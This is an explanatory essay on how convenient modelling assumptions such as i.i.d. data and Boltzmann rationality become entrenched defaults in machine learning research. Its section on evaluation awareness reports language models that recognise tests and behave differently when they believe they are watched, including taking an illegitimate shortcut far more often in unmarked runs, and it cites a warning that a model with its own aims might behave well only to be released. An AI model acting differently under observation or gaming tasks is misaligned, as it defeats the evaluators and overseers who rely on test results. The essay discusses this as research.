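# How convenient modelling assumptions become entrenched in machine learning research

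## Modelling assumptions and how research comes to share them

A modelling assumption is a simplifying statement about data, people or a system that a method needs to work, or that researchers need to analyse it. Machine learning researchers commonly assume that each data point is drawn independently from one unchanging source, or that a person's choices are sensible apart from random slips. Neither assumption is exactly true, but both have supported much successful work.

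*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) defines an assumption as a premise that someone uses to reach a conclusion. The definition comes from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments. If an assumption is false, the conclusion loses that support, though it may still be true.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces several terms using a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The same room can illustrate the other terms needed here. Its temperature at eight in the morning varies from day to day, and a probability distribution describes how often each value occurs. For example, the temperature might be below 64°F on one day in five, between 64°F and 68°F on half of the days, and above 68°F on the rest. Suppose an engineer wants a program to predict the morning temperature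 from the temperature the evening before. She collects a year of records and fits the program to ten months of them, the training data. She keeps back the other two months, the test data, to measure how well the program predicts days it was not fitted to. A good score on the test data is evidence that the program will predict well next winter only if next winter resembles those two months.

### Why no method can do without one

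The year's records do not by themselves determine what the program should predict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, show this with the example of a breakfast that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings. There are eight possible histories, as there would be for a room that is either warm or cold each morning. For any rule that guesses each morning from the ones before it, each pattern of right and wrong guesses corresponds to exactly one history. The rule is therefore right all three times in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong all three times in one. Averaged over all eight, it does no better than a coin flip. This is true both of a rule that predicts each morning will be like the last and of one that always predicts a change.

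*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. An observer knows that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. One of them returns the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which is 9 when x is 0. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0, following the simpler formula x. That preference is reasonable, but it comes from the person rather than the three observations. The past success of simple formulas doesn't justify it either, because expecting that success to continue is another prediction from past cases, and the same counting argument applies to it.

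Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, which some researchers have drawn from such results, that all learning methods are equally unjustified. They point out that giving all eight histories equal weight is itself an assumption, and in effect the assumption that learning is impossible. Standard methods also use a model, here meaning a set of candidate explanations, which the researcher supplies in addition to the data. Researchers can then prove that one method makes better use of that model than another, but theory cannot justify the model itself. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) similarly argues that, in science generally, a model is only as reliable as all its assumptions, which are "never self-justifying".

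### Rewards, policies and choices

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is. In Lambert's thermostat example, the reward is 1 whenever the room is within 2°F of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The thermostat switches the heater at random at first, but actions that lead to more reward become more likely, and over many trials it learns a good policy.

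Nobody can write down a reward function for a pleasant evening or a helpful answer, so researchers try to infer one from what people do. The need for assumptions is especially strong here. Suppose an occupant turns the heater up every evening. She may like warmth and act on it, or she may like the cold and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. The second explanation is absurd, but it fits everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function under some account of how the person turns wishes into actions. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because reversing both the wishes and the way of acting on them gives an explanation of about the same complexity. A method that infers what people want therefore has to assume something about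 how they choose.

Many methods assume a formula. Give each option a score, r. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

P(option 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃)

If three heater settings have scores of 0, 1 and 3 for the occupant, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 23.80. She picks the settings with probabilities of about 4%, 11% and 84%. With only two options, dividing top and bottom by e^r₁ leaves the logistic function of the difference between the scores, d = r₁ − r₂:

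P(option 1 over option 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

The option with the higher score is more likely to win, and its probability of winning rises with the difference between the scores. Two options with equal scores each have a 0.50 probability of winning. A difference of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to about 0.73, and a difference of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10 and 7 give the same probability as scores of 3 and 0.

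### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this formula to language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of requests and good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers to predict which one people would prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model is the policy, a whole answer is the action, and the reward model replaces the reward function that nobody could write. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, OpenAI trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts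 and ran the reinforcement learning on 31,000.

Developers use the logistic function when they fit the reward model. For each pair of answers, they compute d, the score of the answer that the person chose minus the score of the other. The penalty for that pair is the negative logarithm of the logistic function of d. It is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, 0.69 when the two are level, and 3.05 when the chosen answer trails by 3. Developers adjust the network to make the average penalty as low as possible. In the reinforcement learning that follows, they usually add a second penalty that grows as the system drifts from its starting point, since the scores are only a proxy for what people want.

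### Grounds for adopting an assumption

An assumption may rest on evidence, on mathematical convenience or on ease of coding. The engineer has evidence if she times the heater, finds that it warms the room by about 2°F an hour, and uses that figure in her program. She relies on mathematical convenience if she treats the days as independent, even though cold days tend to follow cold days, because the probability of a year's records is then the product of 365 daily probabilities, which she can work with.

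Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) give an example in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. The paper that introduced Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks, offered a theorem about convex problems, where any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, even though the paper was about non-convex problems. Other researchers later showed that the proof was also wrong, but Adam performed strongly anyway.

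Researchers may also favour an assumption because it is easy to code. In Lambert's textbook, the loss for fitting a reward model takes one line of code once the scores have been computed. A rival account of preference that needed a hundred lines would probably start at a disadvantage, whatever its merits. Sometimes an assumption is convenient because it lets the project go ahead. One developer told Mothilal and colleagues that the most basic assumption is that numbers can model human behaviour: "if you know these things are unquantifiable, then there's no work".

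The reasons for making an assumption often overlap, and convenience is not a flaw in itself, because nobody can analyse a fully realistic description of a room or a person. But an assumption that researchers chose for convenience has no other support until somebody checks it, and someone who reads it ten years later may not know that it was never checked.

### How an assumption becomes a default

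A default is the assumption, formula or setting that researchers use unless they have a reason not to. It is entrenched when most work in an area uses it without justifying it again, so researchers who depart from it have to defend doing so. Defaults in machine learning include the assumptions that data points are drawn independently from the same distribution, that people choose according to Boltzmann rationality or the Bradley-Terry model (which correspond to the softmax and logistic functions), that people judge behaviour by summed reward, that human values stay fixed, and that neural networks represent information as sparse linear features. Other defaults include a formula for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers, and lines of training code that people copied without checking.

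Authors often leave their modelling assumptions unstated. *Synergy between Machine/Deep Learning and Software Engineering* (2020), a review of 891 studies, notes that the studies rarely used the word "assumption". Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners and found that teams tend to examine an assumption only after something surprises them. One technical lead described going back to look for a flaw in the data when a model scored much better than expected. Only two of the 22 worked in academia, so the finding applies to research only loosely at best.

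Citation is one of several ways an assumption spreads between research groups, and it can lead them to treat a guess as fact. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network. The original paper credited the technique's success to reducing "internal covariate shift", which it never precisely defined, and later authors repeated the explanation as "well-known". A similar pattern appears in medicine, where *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes how supporters of a lung operation cited one another heavily but only twice cited a paper that questioned its benefit.

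Textbooks teach newcomers one formula as the standard, as Lambert's does with the Bradley-Terry reward model. People who use shared code adopt its assumptions before they have thought about them; Lambert reports that most reward models follow the pattern of a ready-made component in a public software library. Researchers who compare methods on the same benchmark, a public test, commit themselves to the same view of the task. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that researchers now justify a new method largely by beating the best earlier score. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. Many developers also adapt a shared base model, a large trained network, and so inherit choices that its makers made. *Anatomy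 of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on the Hugging Face platform, found that models from the same family have more traits in common.

### False assumptions and harmful ones

Misspecification is a mismatch between the model a method assumes and the process that produced the data. Nearly every method has some, and how much it matters depends on what the method is used for. Suppose the engineer's program assumes that heat spreads evenly, but the corner by the window stays 3°F colder than the rest of the room. A person at a desk in the middle will never notice the error, but the same error may kill a tropical plant on the windowsill.

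A direct test checks an assumption against data or proof, rather than only measuring the performance of a method built on it. For example, putting a thermometer in each corner of a room directly tests the assumption that the room is evenly heated. Asking someone at a desk in the room whether she is comfortable does not, although her answer may be all that anyone needs. Similarly, when Lambert calls the logistic formula "a useful approximation of human preferences" that often works well in RLHF, the evidence is about how well the formula works in practice, not whether its assumptions are true.

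Benchmarks helped researchers compare models even though the way they were used broke the rules of statistical theory. Hardt recounts that the theory prescribed keeping test data locked away, but researchers put the test sets online and competed on them for years. Models' absolute scores did not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but their rankings mostly did. Rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agreed with those on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on a noisy dataset made as unlike ImageNet as they could manage, the ranking stayed the same. Benchmarks were therefore a sound way to tell which method was better, but their accuracy figures could not be taken at face value. Hardt adds that this stability has not lasted. Language models train on much of the web, so evaluators cannot control what is in their training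 data, and adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order at the top.

Whether a false assumption does harm depends on what people use it for and how much a method relies on it. A reward model with slightly wrong scores may still pick the better of two answers nearly every time. But reinforcement learning pushes a system towards the highest-scoring answers, which can include some whose scores are badly wrong.

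The history of a default comes down to a handful of questions:

- Who introduced the assumption, and with what caveats? The original authors may have stated limits that later papers dropped.
- What objections were already in print? If critics had published first, ignorance is a poor explanation for what followed.
- How did the assumption spread, and through which of the channels above?
- When did the first direct test come? A long run of good results from methods built on the assumption does not count as one.
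- What did the test find, and how large was the error for the uses people actually had?
- Did the default change? If the test found the assumption good enough, keeping it was the right response.

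## Independent and identically distributed data

Most machine learning theory and most everyday testing rely on the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Seldin (2026) gives the standard form in *Machine Learning*, a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen. A training set is a list of n pairs, (X₁, Y₁) to (Xₙ, Yₙ), where X is the program's input and Y is the correct output. Each pair is drawn independently from the same distribution, p(X, Y), which is fixed but unknown. Every new case the program is later given also comes from that distribution.

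Independence means that one draw carries no information about the next. Identical distribution means that p(X, Y) is the same for the first training item and for a case seen next year. The engineer's temperature records violate independence because her cold days cluster together. They will also violate identical distribution if the landlord insulates the walls over the summer, because next winter's mornings will then come from a different distribution. Researchers use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the data used for training or testing and the data met in use.

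### The error margin of a test

Suppose a finished program gets 8% of a 10,000-item test set wrong. Its true error rate, over all the cases that the distribution could produce, may be somewhat higher. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how much higher. If L is the true error rate, L̂ is the rate on n test items and ε is a margin, then

P(L ≥ L̂ + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

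Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 0.0122 for 10,000 items. The engineer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 9.2%. With 100 items, the margin would be 12.2 percentage points. The result holds for any program and any distribution, which explains much of its appeal.

Seldin also covers the case where a researcher compares M programs and keeps the best, which multiplies the right-hand side by M. The margin grows slowly with M, and for 10,000 items it is 2.2 points with 1,000 programs and 2.9 points with a million. But the researcher must fix the set of programs before seeing any results on those items. Seldin warns students that calling some data a test set does not make it one. If someone dislikes a test result, tries another method and keeps whichever scores better, they have used the test set to choose,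 and the better score is no longer an unbiased estimate.

The formula for the margin also assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the 10,000 items are video frames, 100 from each of 100 videos, and the frames from any one video are so alike that the program gets them all right or all wrong. The test then has only 100 independent observations, so the correct margin is 12.2 points, ten times what the formula gives for 10,000 items. Seldin notes that with some kinds of dependence, the measured error may never converge to the true error, however much data there is.

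Training also relies on independence. In *Quantitative probing*, Grünbaum, Stern and Lang (2022) trace the usual practice of adding up a program's errors item by item to the fact that independent probabilities multiply. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the program that makes the data most probable also has the smallest total penalty.

### The random split

Identical distribution makes the average error on held-back data a fair estimate of the average error in use. If the test data and the data in use are distributed differently, a larger test set cannot correct the estimate. For example, a program might recognise pedestrians correctly 95% of the time by day and 60% at night. If all the test photographs were taken by day but half of the use is at night, the test will show an accuracy of about 95%, while accuracy in use will be 77.5%. Adding more daytime photographs would only make the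 estimate of daytime accuracy more precise.

Seldin recommends shuffling the data before splitting it, unless the order carries information worth keeping. In theory it does not matter which items go into the test set, but somebody may have sorted the file, perhaps alphabetically. His example of an order worth keeping is product reviews sorted by date, where training on the earlier reviews and testing on the later ones shows how performance changes over time. Shuffling would hide that change by putting reviews from every month in both the training and test sets. The engineer would have the same problem if she picked her test days at random, because most of them would be next to a training day with similar weather, and the test would overstate how well her program works.

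### From life tables to library code

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins its history of prediction with a life table that the astronomer Edmond Halley made in 1693 from records of births and deaths in Breslau, now Wrocław. The table lists 417 people aged 43 and 407 aged 44, which implies that a 43-year-old had about a 2.4% chance of dying within the year. Halley used such odds to price annuities, which the English crown was then selling. Pricing English annuities this way requires assuming that people in England die at the same rates as people in Breslau.

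In 1922 the statistician Ronald Fisher gave the idea its general form, treating the data at hand as a random sample from a hypothetical infinite population. Early machine learning did not always need this assumption. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron was a machine of the late 1950s that learned to sort images, and researchers soon proved a limit on how many mistakes it could make. Hardt and Recht explain that the limit applied to any sequence of examples that a linear rule could separate perfectly, in any order.

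In a 1971 paper, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, studied when error rates measured on a sample come close to the true rates for every rule in a large set at once. They explicitly assumed independent draws from a fixed distribution but almost nothing else about that distribution, and this allowed them to prove strong theorems. Vapnik's *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1995) includes the assumption in its definition of the learning problem. Schölkopf's *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) cites this line of work for the guarantee that suitable algorithms, given enough i.i.d. data, approach the lowest achievable error.

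Shared datasets then spread the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed well beyond theory. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) dates the popularity of benchmarks to the 1980s, when researchers began to use a common repository at the University of California, Irvine, and US government agencies sponsored challenges. Benchmarks typically come already split into training and test sets, so anyone who downloads one also takes on the assumption. Software had a similar effect. The standard splitting function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, shuffles the data and sets aside a quarter of it by default. The library's guide warns that real data rarely satisfy the assumption, and the library offers functions that split by time or by group, but users have to know to look for them.

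Researchers also rearrange data to fit the i.i.d. assumption. Schölkopf gives the example of experience replay, which DeepMind used in programs that learn by trial and error. The program stores its observations and later trains on them in shuffled order, so that each training example no longer follows from the one before. He argues that much of the field's success has come on problems where the data were already i.i.d. or had been made so. Grünbaum and colleagues add that researchers seldom mention the assumption because it is deeply ingrained.

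### What the direct tests found

Critics objected to the assumption well before the best-known tests of it. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), David Hand argued that the populations classifiers are used on, such as loan applicants, change after the classifier is built, and that these changes could outweigh the small gains reported in laboratory comparisons. Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), trained image classifiers on one collection and tested them on others, where they often did much worse.

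Recht and colleagues (2019) ran a stricter test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They tried to build a new test set from the same distribution as the original by following the same collection process. They gathered candidate images from Flickr, asked crowd workers whether each showed the object in its label, and kept 10,000. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set, which was equivalent to about five years of progress and far too large a loss for Hoeffding's margin to explain. On a similar rebuild of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

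Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models barely changed. If years of competition had caused models to overfit the old test images, the latest gains should have shrunk on the new set. Liao and colleagues, reviewing this and other studies, report that even a decade of reusing popular test sets had caused little or no overfitting.

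The new images were probably slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only images that nearly all the workers had approved, accuracy returned to about its old level. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a likely reason in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. When only a few workers judge each image, some images pass by luck, so matching two collections on these noisy approval rates leaves the new one harder than it looks. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Even a careful team trying to copy a distribution had missed it by enough to affect the results.

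In ordinary use, a model can meet data that differ substantially from its training data. Koh, Sagawa, Marklund and colleagues (2021) assembled ten datasets with realistic shifts of this kind in *WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*. In one, a model with standard training on slides from three hospitals had to detect tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. It was right on 93.2% of held-back patches from those hospitals but only 70.3% of patches from a new one. In another, a model identified animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Its score on a measure that weights all species equally fell from 47.0 to 31.0 when the cameras were in new places. Training methods designed for robustness mostly failed to close these gaps. The team also found real shifts that did little damage, including some between driving scenes, and left them out of the benchmark. A change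 in the data is therefore a reason to test a model again, but does not by itself show that the model will fail.

An ordinary test set can also fail to distinguish models that will behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. All 50 scored about 76% on the standard ImageNet test, but their scores on pixelated versions of the images were more than ten times as spread out. The training data had not determined which of many equally good rules a copy would learn, much as three observations could not determine the function in the earlier example. A random split could not reveal the difference, because its test set contains only cases like those in training.

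Data leakage, a more mundane failure, happens when information that would be unavailable in real use reaches the training process and inflates the test score. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a sister dataset of CIFAR-10, had duplicates in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered models' accuracy by as much as 14% in relative terms. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected published reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex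 models' advantage disappeared.

The count of 294 covers only papers that somebody had checked and found wrong, so it is not an error rate. Leakage is also easier to fix than a shift between hospitals. The researcher can usually split the data properly and run the test again, but nobody can hold back test data from a hospital that has not yet bought the software.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

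Those image results are now dated, because they describe models that mostly learned from one curated dataset. *Learning Transferable Visual Models from Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and an older network both scored about 76% on ImageNet, but on sketches of the same objects CLIP scored 60% and the older network 25%. By 2025, the blurred and noisy images used in the standard tests were too familiar to such models to count as new. Li, Klein, Brendel and colleagues therefore designed six unfamiliar distortions for *LAION-C* (2025), and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

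Researchers disagree about what this progress consists of. Models may have learned to handle unfamiliar images, or their training data may have grown until few images are unfamiliar. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) by training CLIP-style models on web images after removing drawings, paintings and other renditions. The models lost much of their advantage on such pictures, which favours the second explanation, at least for those models. The distinction matters mainly for images unlike those on the web, such as scans from a new kind of medical scanner.

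Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a test like the ImageNet re-test on language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* used new problems written to match a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models lost little. The guarantee is no stronger for those models, because it still requires test and use to share a distribution. Seldin's 2026 textbook also describes a problem that broader training data cannot solve, in which predictions change the outcomes they predict. If a program forecasts congestion on a network link and the operator reroutes traffic in response, an otherwise accurate forecast becomes wrong.

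### Why the default survived

Researchers had good reasons to keep the assumption. They stated it openly. Seldin, for example, gives it in the definition of a training set and later devotes a section to how it fails. It also works well for choosing between models, as the stable rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suggest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) found that, for many shifts, models' accuracy on shifted data rose nearly linearly with their accuracy on familiar data. The tissue slides from WILDS were among the exceptions.

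Researchers also had alternatives to the i.i.d. assumption, such as online learning, though each has limitations. In online learning, the program makes one prediction at a time and then sees the right answer, and the theory can allow an opponent to choose the data. The usual measure is regret, the number of extra mistakes compared with the best single rule in hindsight. Without assuming i.i.d. data, a standard method that takes a weighted vote among N rules has an expected regret of at most √(T ln N / 2) over T rounds. With 10 rules and 10,000 rounds, that is at most about 107 extra mistakes, or 1.1 per hundred predictions. But the best of the ten rules may be poor, and the method needs the right answer after each prediction. For a tumour classifier, that answer may take months to arrive, or never arrive.

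Researchers use causal methods to model how data arise, so that they can predict what will happen when something changes. Schölkopf's example is a web shop that sees a customer looking for a laptop bag and recommends a laptop. The two purchases go together in past data, but she probably wants the bag because she already owns a laptop. Making a recommendation is an intervention, and past sales alone do not show its effect. Grünbaum and colleagues explain that held-back observations cannot show whether a model predicts the effects of an intervention correctly, because the intervention changes the distribution. They propose comparing the model's other predictions with effects that experts already know, such as that a sprinkler makes a lawn wetter. Researchers who use causal methods therefore replace the i.i.d. assumption with assumptions about causes.

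Methods for coping with shifts also had a disappointing record. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many of them on seven image datasets under equal conditions, and none beat well-tuned standard training by more than about one percentage point. It was therefore sensible for researchers in 2020 to keep standard training and add a test on shifted data. This is roughly what they did, keeping the random split as the default and commonly adding tests such as the rebuilt ImageNet.

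### When a model can recognise a test

Developers test language models for dangerous behaviour before release and use the results to predict what the models will do afterwards. These predictions depend on the tests resembling real use in the ways that affect the model's behaviour. With tissue slides, any mismatch comes from accidental differences in equipment or patients, but a capable language model can also notice that a scenario looks artificial, and may behave differently for that reason. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), years before models could do this reliably, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues warned that a system with aims of its own might behave well in training so that its developers would release it.

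cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post, separates two properties that are easy to confuse. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluation invariance is the degree to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes so. A fully invariant model could recognise every test and the results would still carry over to use.

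Evaluation awareness is now very common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before release, warned in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure alone does not show that the test misled anyone, because if the model considered this just as often in real tasks, test and use would still look alike to it. Comparing the two would require the rate in ordinary use and evidence that considering the possibility changes what the model does.

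Anthropic has some evidence on the second point. According to cheema, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge then scored how much awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the audit transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Safety assessors need to know the direction because awareness of a test could make a model's choice better or worse than it would otherwise have been.

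In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, then repeated it with one extra line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. An evaluator who ran only the version with the line would have reported 7% for Fable 5.2, and thousands more runs would have given the same answer with a smaller margin of error. The findings, which peralice calls very tentative, come from a couple of days' work and one obviously artificial environment, so the 34% is not an estimate of behaviour in real use either.

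Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that simulates real deployment settings, built because models may recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. Realism gets harder to achieve as models get better at spotting what is missing, and evaluators cannot be sure they have succeeded, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its safety case the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

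## Boltzmann rationality, or people as noisy optimisers

Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. People who behave this way usually choose well, and they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Their mistakes are independent, so knowing that someone chose badly yesterday does not help predict whether she will make the same mistake today. The assumption is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used the same exponential form to describe how often particles of a gas have a given energy.

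The assumption matters most in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function behind a person's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. A robot could use the inferred reward function to help the person, or to do the same job somewhere she has never done it.

### Single actions and whole paths

Early methods, such as the one Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, assumed that the person behaves optimally. But real demonstrations contain mistakes, so there may be no informative reward function under which every action was optimal. A model with noise gives every action some probability, so researchers can look for the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable.

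In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the softmax formula to one action at a time:

P(action a in situation s) ∝ e^(β Q(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The parameter β, which Ramachandran and Amir wrote as α, measures how reliably she picks good actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. The three heater settings with scores of 0, 1 and 3 had probabilities of 4%, 11% and 84% because β was 1. With a β of 0.5 they become 14%, 23% and 63%, and with a β of 2, 0.2%, 2% and 98%.

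Nobody can measure β from choices alone. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. An observer therefore cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to a whole trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish:

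P(trajectory) ∝ e^(β × total reward along the trajectory)

They left out β because scaling the rewards has the same effect. The formula is exact when each action has a predictable result, and they used an approximation for cases where chance affects the result.

The two formulas can assign different probabilities to the same path. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good paths lead from A to B. Path 3 branches off at the first fork, while paths 1 and 2 separate later. The trajectory formula gives each path a probability of one third. The action formula splits the probability equally at the first fork, so path 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues considered this a fault, because equally good paths should be equally likely. They added that under the action formula, the best course of action may not be the most probable one.

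They compared the formulas on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who had covered more than 100,000 miles. Each method used a fifth of the usable trips to estimate how much drivers disliked each kind of road and turn, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points. The trajectory formula's predictions matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action formula and 72.4% for a simple estimate of the fastest route.

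Both formulas were useful for predicting routes, but the comparison did not test whether drivers' departures from the best route were random. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of preferences to all 25 drivers, so if one driver took the same odd detour every day, the detour could only count as noise in the model.

### Luce's rule and Debreu's objection

The formula is much older than inverse reinforcement learning. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed its general form in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). In Luce's model, each option has a positive weight, and a person picks it with probability equal to its share of the total weight. Roger Shepard had used a similar ratio in 1957 to model how often people confuse one stimulus with another.

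Luce derived his rule from an axiom that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If someone is twice as likely to choose tea as coffee, that ratio must stay the same when juice is added.

The exponential follows if the odds also depend only on the difference in value. Suppose tea is worth d₁ more than coffee, and coffee is worth d₂ more than juice. The odds of tea over juice are the odds of tea over coffee multiplied by the odds of coffee over juice, while the difference in value between tea and juice is d₁ + d₂. The odds must therefore be a function that turns sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials, e^(βd). The argument works only with at least three options, because with two, many other curves satisfy the axiom.

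In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu gave a counterexample. He imagined a choice between a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. Suppose a listener picks the Debussy 60% of the time against either Beethoven recording, and has no preference between the conductors. Luce's rule gives the three recordings weights of 3, 2 and 2, so when all three are on offer, she should pick the Debussy with probability 3/7 (43%) and each Beethoven with probability 2/7 (29%).

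But a second recording of the symphony gives her little reason to change her mind about Debussy, so she would probably still choose the Debussy about 60% of the time and split the rest between the two recordings of the symphony. The rule wrongly moves 17 percentage points from Debussy to Beethoven because the shop stocks a near-duplicate. Later authors replaced the recordings with two buses of different colours and a train. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) call this the best-known violation of Luce's model and note that experiments have since documented systematic violations.

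The same problem arises when the options are pieces of text. Pitis describes a language model choosing among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the other answer 9%. In 1978 the economist Daniel McFadden offered a remedy, the nested logit model, which groups similar options. In Pitis's example, the odds of picking the group of ten over the single answer become 10^k to 1, where k usually lies between 0 and 1. When k is 1, the paraphrases count as fully separate options and keep their 91%. When k is 0.5, their share falls to 76%, and as k approaches 0 it approaches 50%.

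Debreu's argument also applies to the three paths from A to B. If paths 1 and 2 differ by a single block, they are nearly the same route, and the 50%, 25% and 25% split that Ziebart and colleagues rejected looks more sensible than equal thirds. In this example, the formula that did better on the taxi data counts near-duplicates separately.

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman raised a different objection. They showed that people's errors of judgement are often systematic, with many people making the same mistake in the same direction. Such errors do not cancel out over many observations, as random slips partly do. When researchers adopted the formula for inverse reinforcement learning, this objection had been in print for about three decades and Debreu's for more than four.

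### Reasons for using it anyway

Ramachandran and Amir justified the exponential formula briefly. They assumed that the person tries to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy, and wrote that the formula satisfies these assumptions and "is easy to reason with". Because each action depends only on the current situation, the probability of a whole record is a product of separate terms. Their sampling method also needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two candidate reward functions, so it avoids computing a total over all of them. They tested the method on simulated agents, including one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. It recovered the agents' rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method.

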